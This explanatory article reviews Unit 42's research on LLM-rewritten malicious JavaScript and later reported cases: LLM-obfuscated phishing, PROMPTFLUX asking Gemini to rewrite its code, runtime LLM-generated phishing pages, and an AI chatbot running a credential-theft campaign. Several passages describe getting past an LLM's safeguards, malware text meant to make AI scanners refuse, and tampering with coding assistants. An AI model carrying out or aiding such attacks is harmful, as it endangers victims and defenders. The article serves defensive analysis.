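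Other researchers have run the test missing from Unit 42's account. In *LLM-Driven Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks on Android Malware Detectors* (2025), retraining three detectors on 200 adversarial examples reduced the same attack's success rate by more than 30% on average. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) reports near-perfect resistance to defined attacks in the machine learning part of a commercial antivirus product, with no loss of performance on unmodified files. These results may not extend to unfamiliar attacks because, as Rullo points out, evaluations of adversarial training usually use the same attack methods for training and testing.

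### The detector in use

Unit 42 deployed a retrained detector in Advanced URL Filtering, Palo Alto Networks' service for blocking dangerous web pages. The company trained it on "tens of thousands" of rewritten scripts, more than the 10,000 in the experiment, so the 10% gain may not apply exactly to the deployed version.

Unit 42 describes three phishing scripts that this detector caught in November 2024, before they appeared on VirusTotal. They closely resembled older phishing scripts but had small changes, such as renamed variables, obfuscation or slightly different functions. One was similar to a script from May 2022 but also sent stolen passwords through Telegram. Another, on a Korean-language page, sent stolen passwords to a legitimate form-hosting service. The third changed the page's background to match the victim's email domain and disabled right-clicking to make inspection harder.

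Augmentation should help a detector ignore modest changes like these. Unit 42 doesn't say that attackers used an LLM to make them, or that the previous detector would have missed the scripts.

The article also gives two figures for the detector's weekly output, thousands of new phishing and malware webpages in the summary and tens of thousands of JavaScript-based attacks in the conclusion. Both could be correct if the larger figure includes repeated attacks or pages already known to the company, but Unit 42 doesn't explain the difference. Neither figure shows how many attacks the detector would have missed without the retraining.

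## LLM-written code in attacks since 2025

Unit 42 warned in its 2024 study that criminals could easily use LLMs to disguise existing malware, but gave no example of this happening. Security companies have since described several likely cases. They can rarely be certain, because a finished script contains no record of who or what wrote it. The security company ThreatDown reports in *Has AI changed malicious script obfuscation techniques?* that analysts suspect criminals of using AI for obfuscation but can't tell how widespread this is.

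### A phishing file full of business terms

On 18 August 2025, Microsoft detected a phishing campaign aimed mainly at organisations in the United States. The attackers used a small business's hacked email account to send a fake file-sharing notice. The attachment was named to look like a six-page PDF but was an SVG file, an image format that can contain JavaScript. Opening it sent the browser to a page with a CAPTCHA. Microsoft blocked the campaign at that point and thought a fake sign-in page very likely came next.

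The file's code described a business dashboard, with chart bars and month labels that were invisible on screen. A long run of words such as "revenue", "operations" and "shares" encoded the malicious instructions. A script in the file turned sequences of these words back into working code.

Microsoft's analysts suspected that the attacker had used AI, so they asked Security Copilot, the company's own AI assistant. It judged that an LLM had very likely written the code and gave five signs:

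- The names of functions and variables joined long English descriptions to random characters.
- The code had many neat, repetitive modules and was more elaborate than its task required.
- The comments were wordy, generic and full of formal business language.
- The disguise was thorough but formulaic.
- The file included formal XML elements that the attack did not need.

This is fairly weak evidence. One AI system was judging whether another had written the code, after the analysts already suspected this, and Microsoft gives no error rate for such judgements. A programmer using an obfuscation tool could also have produced the random characters.

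Microsoft could block the code without knowing who wrote it. The emails had the same address as sender and recipient, with the real targets in the blind copy field. An SVG file posing as a PDF was suspicious in itself, and it led to a domain that Microsoft had already linked to phishing. The phishing site tracked visitors and fingerprinted their browsers. The SVG file also contained obfuscated code, the only one of these signs that a more natural-looking rewrite might have removed.

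Microsoft concluded that AI-written obfuscation often leaves new traces that help defenders. Unit 42 had claimed that LLM rewrites look natural, citing its entropy comparison. Both can be right, because the two companies examined different kinds of code. Unit 42 asked for modest changes to ordinary scripts, whereas the SVG file Microsoft examined encoded its instructions in a way no legitimate web developer would. A long run of English business words probably has fairly normal entropy but looks absurd to a human reader.

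Microsoft could also describe only a campaign it had caught. If an LLM had written unremarkable JavaScript for another attacker, analysts would have had less reason to notice it. Relying on traces of LLM authorship to detect attacks is also risky, because legitimate developers use LLMs too.

### Malware that asks an LLM to rewrite it

The attacker in Microsoft's case had presumably prepared the file in advance. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes malware that contacts an LLM while running. PROMPTFLUX, which Google found in June 2025, was the closest to Unit 42's idea. It was a dropper (a program that installs other malware) written in the Windows scripting language VBScript. One module, called "Thinking Robot", regularly requested new code from Google's Gemini model to evade antivirus software. Another version prompted Gemini to rewrite the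 program's entire source code every hour. Each new copy had to include the rewriting instructions and the Gemini access key so that it could produce the next one.

A working program of this kind could make a signature obsolete within an hour, but PROMPTFLUX was unfinished. Its developer had disabled the function that would have updated the program, and Google found that the malware could not compromise a device or network. Google also disabled the accounts and other assets behind it. Malware that depends on a company's LLM has this weakness, because it stops changing when the company cuts off access.

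Google's account of PROMPTFLUX mentions no step that tested the new code. Without a behaviour check like Unit 42's, errors build up. If each rewrite has a 95% chance of working and is based on the previous copy, the chance that the program still works after a day of hourly rewrites is 0.95²⁴, or about 29%. Even at 99% per rewrite, it is about 79%. PROMPTFLUX also had no detector's score to guide its rewrites, so a new version might have been no harder to detect than the old one.

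Google listed five malware families with new AI features, three of which it had seen in real attacks.

| Malware | Use of AI | Status in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Asks Gemini to rewrite its code | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | Has an LLM write scripts that search, steal and encrypt files | Experimental |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Has an LLM write Windows commands that collect documents and system information | Seen in attacks |
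| QUIETVAULT | Uses AI tools already on the victim's computer to look for secrets | Seen in attacks |
| FRUITSHELL | Contains text meant to get past LLM-based security tools | Seen in attacks |

None of the three used an LLM to rewrite itself. PROMPTSTEAL, which the Russian state-backed group APT28 used against Ukraine, was the first malware Google had seen query an LLM in a live operation. It queried the LLM to get commands. The list can't show how many attackers were using LLMs to rewrite malware before releasing it, the method Unit 42 studied, because malware rewritten this way doesn't need to contain a request to an LLM.

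### A phishing page that requests its own code

In January 2026 Unit 42 published a follow-up in which an LLM wrote the malicious JavaScript after a web page had loaded in the victim's browser. The researchers started with a page from LogoKit, a real phishing campaign. Its original script adapted the page to the victim's email address and sent the stolen password to the attacker. They replaced this script with plain-language descriptions of what the code should do. The page sent these descriptions to a popular LLM service, received JavaScript in return and ran it. This produced a working phishing page that imitated a real brand, with differently written code on each visit.

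This is a new form of runtime assembly, in which a page assembles malicious code in the browser after loading. The fake Apple page that PhishingJS detected in 2021 used an older version, in which the script contained the malicious content in encrypted form. In the new version, the malicious code doesn't exist until the LLM writes it, and it arrives from a domain that many networks trust.

Unit 42 reports that 36% of the malicious webpages it detects each day assemble code at runtime. That figure covers established methods, such as decoding or downloading a script and then running it, and does not measure how many pages use LLMs. The title of ITPro's article, *Hackers are using LLMs to generate malicious JavaScript in real time*, presents the technique as something criminals already do, but the article describes a proof of concept.

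The technique has practical weaknesses. The model sometimes made coding errors, and even with refined instructions, its code worked only "in most instances". A phishing page that fails for some victims may still be profitable, so these errors matter less to a criminal than to a legitimate developer. The instructions also have to reach the browser. If they are in the page, defenders can search for them, and they may be the same on every visit even though the resulting code changes. Unit 42 argues that defenders will struggle to judge plain-language instructions as code without giving each one to an LLM. Defenders could also look for pages that contact an LLM service for no obvious reason, though an attacker could hide this by sending the requests through another server.

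A detector that reads only the delivered page can't score a script that arrives later, however many rewritten examples it has trained on. Unit 42 therefore recommends analysing behaviour in the browser as the code runs. It also suggests opening suspicious pages in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and examining the finished page. It advises employers to restrict unapproved LLM services, but admits this is only a partial solution.

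Behaviour analysis makes sense here because the attacker can vary the code but still has to show a convincing form and collect the password. Legitimate login pages do both too, so a tool must determine whether the page is imitating someone else's or sending the password to the wrong place. Unit 42 doesn't report how often its browser protection succeeds at this or how often it blocks legitimate pages.

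### Decoy code in real operations

Evidence of LLM-written disguises in real attacks became stronger in 2026. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes two malware families, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, used against Ukrainian organisations in attacks that Google linked to Russia. Both contained LLM-written decoy code, a form of dead code insertion, which was one of Unit 42's rewriting instructions. LONGSTREAM, which downloads other malware, had blocks of coherent but inactive code for unrelated administrative tasks. It contained 32 checks of whether the computer was on daylight saving time.

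CANFAIL's disguise was even less subtle, because comments in its source code identified the unused blocks. This was probably because the attacker had asked the LLM for filler and the LLM had labelled it. An attacker could remove such comments in seconds, so they are a poor basis for long-term detection.

These two families confirm Unit 42's general warning that attackers would use LLMs to make malicious code look harmless, but they don't show anyone using its method, in which an LLM rewrites known malicious scripts step by step against a detector. Google describes the families only as malware developed with AI assistance, and it doesn't report how much the decoy code reduced detection.

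The September edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), subtitled *From Prompting to Autonomy*, covers attacks in which AI did much more of the work. Mitchell's *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (2026) describes how criminals who had broken into a cloud system used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a campaign to steal passwords and keys in bulk. The AI ran scans, fixed problems and rotated internet addresses with little human input. The campaign took less than six hours. It yielded thousands of credentials, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026).

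The same report covers DUSTMAKER, a JavaScript program that steals credentials from software developers. The criminal group UNC6780 used it in attacks on public code libraries. DUSTMAKER interfered with victims' AI coding assistants, which is a different use of AI from having an LLM disguise the malware.

### Can LLMs now write malware from scratch?

The 2024 study rested partly on the premise that LLMs "struggle to create malware from scratch" but rewrite it well. That premise fairly described Unit 42's own tests at the time but is now out of date. A chatbot can build and run a credential theft campaign in an afternoon, which is far more than the brittle, single-task samples of 2024 could do. Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote in November 2026 that attackers were increasingly moving from basic prompting to autonomous systems of several AI agents.

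LLMs are also helping attackers find new ways into computers. The May report describes criminals who planned to use a zero-day exploit, an attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The exploit let someone with a valid password skip the second login step in a popular administration tool. Google had high confidence that an AI model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit. The script was full of tutorial-style explanations and included an invented severity score. The flaw was a mistaken assumption in the program's logic, a kind of error that conventional scanning tools tend to miss. Google may have prevented the attack by finding the exploit before the criminals used it.

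Unit 42's browser demonstration suggests the same thing. The LLM wrote the code itself from only a description, although the researchers had based that description on an existing campaign.

Some AI features in malware still have little practical effect. According to daily.dev, a news site for developers, Unit 42 analysed a password-stealing program that prompted OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo for the names of evasion techniques, then logged the names but used none of the techniques. The failure was in the program, not the model's answers, and GPT-3.5 is very old, so this case is weak evidence of what current LLMs can write.

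Attackers have less need for the rewriting method now that LLMs write better code, but it is still useful. An attacker can now request a new phishing script instead of disguising an old one, and the new script may have less in common with a detector's training data. Rewriting still has the advantage of starting from a script that is known to work, so the attacker can check each variant against the original. A script written from a description has no original to compare with, so someone has to test it another way.

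### Attackers, defenders and repeated attempts

Defenders start with advantages in using LLM rewriting. They have the detector's exact scores, large collections of labelled scripts, and tools to check that variants still work. They can also produce variants before criminals do, and the 10% gain suggests that doing so has some value.

Attackers can imitate much of this with a substitute detector and their own tests. They need only one variant that works, whereas defenders have to stop as many as possible without blocking legitimate websites. If a retrained detector missed 10% of variants, and each variant's chance of getting through were independent of the others, an attacker with 22 variants would have about a 90% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90). The real figure would be lower because variants of the same script share features and tend to be caught together, but attackers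 can easily produce more.

How much this matters depends on the attack. A phisher who sends a different variant to each of 1,000 people would get past this detector to about 100 of them, compared with 880 at the 88% miss rate in Unit 42's evasion test. In that case, retraining would have prevented most of the harm. But an attacker who wants access to one company can keep trying and may need to succeed only once.

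Attackers can change tactics after a defender retrains the detector. McFadden and colleagues' Android results showed that protection can fall sharply when an attack uses changes the detector never trained on. The defender can retrain again, but has to collect examples, check for false alarms and distribute the new version, and a six-hour campaign could be over by then. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, expects criminals to favour "attacks that are faster than we can respond to".

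UNC6780 put text about biological and nuclear weapons in its malware's comments so that AI security scanners would refuse to inspect the code, according to CTech's *Cybercriminals are turning AI’s safety guardrails against it*. A classifier such as PhishingJS doesn't follow instructions or refuse requests, so it should be immune to this trick, though added text can still shift its score. A company using an LLM scanner could treat a refusal as a reason to inspect the code more closely.

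Defenders are probably best off combining retraining with signals that are harder for an LLM to change. Microsoft caught the SVG campaign largely through its emails, its infrastructure and the behaviour of its website, which new variable names would not have affected. Attackers can also change domains and email tactics, but that takes more than rewriting the script again.

### What Unit 42 disclosed and what it sells

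In 2024 Unit 42 published the steps of its algorithm, examples of its rewriting instructions, the scores from one worked example and the digital fingerprints of three malicious scripts. It did not publish the detector, the behaviour analysis tool, the 10,000 variants or the name of the LLM. This was a reasonable balance, because the individual changes were already common in obfuscation tools and greedy search is a standard technique. A capable attacker learned little beyond the fact that the combination worked, while defenders gained a method they could apply to their own detectors.

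The 2026 article had more potential for harm because it described a new kind of attack and involved getting past an LLM's safeguards. Unit 42 withheld the name of the LLM service to limit misuse. This probably gave little protection, since Unit 42 also wrote that the technique could work with a number of models and included an example of a successful request. Withholding the example would have been a stronger precaution. Palo Alto Networks shared both sets of findings with other members of the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies, giving competitors a chance to prepare.

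Safety doesn't explain every omission. Publishing the false alarm rates, the baseline for the 10% gain, and the success rates for the browser protection would have helped attackers very little.

Palo Alto Networks also has a commercial interest in both conclusions. The 2024 article leads to a retrained detector in its Advanced URL Filtering product. In the 2026 article, the company calls for behaviour analysis in the browser and promotes its own Prisma Browser, which it says blocks these attacks from the first attempt. Starov, who manages the company's web security research, makes both arguments in a keynote abstract that recommends AI-powered detectors alongside protection in the browser.

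The company's general advice has support from outside the company. Ren and colleagues, who were not selling a product, also recommended following static analysis with behaviour analysis. Microsoft's case shows the value of looking beyond the code, although Microsoft sells security products too. The article gives no test results to support the company's claim that Prisma Browser stops such attacks at the first attempt.
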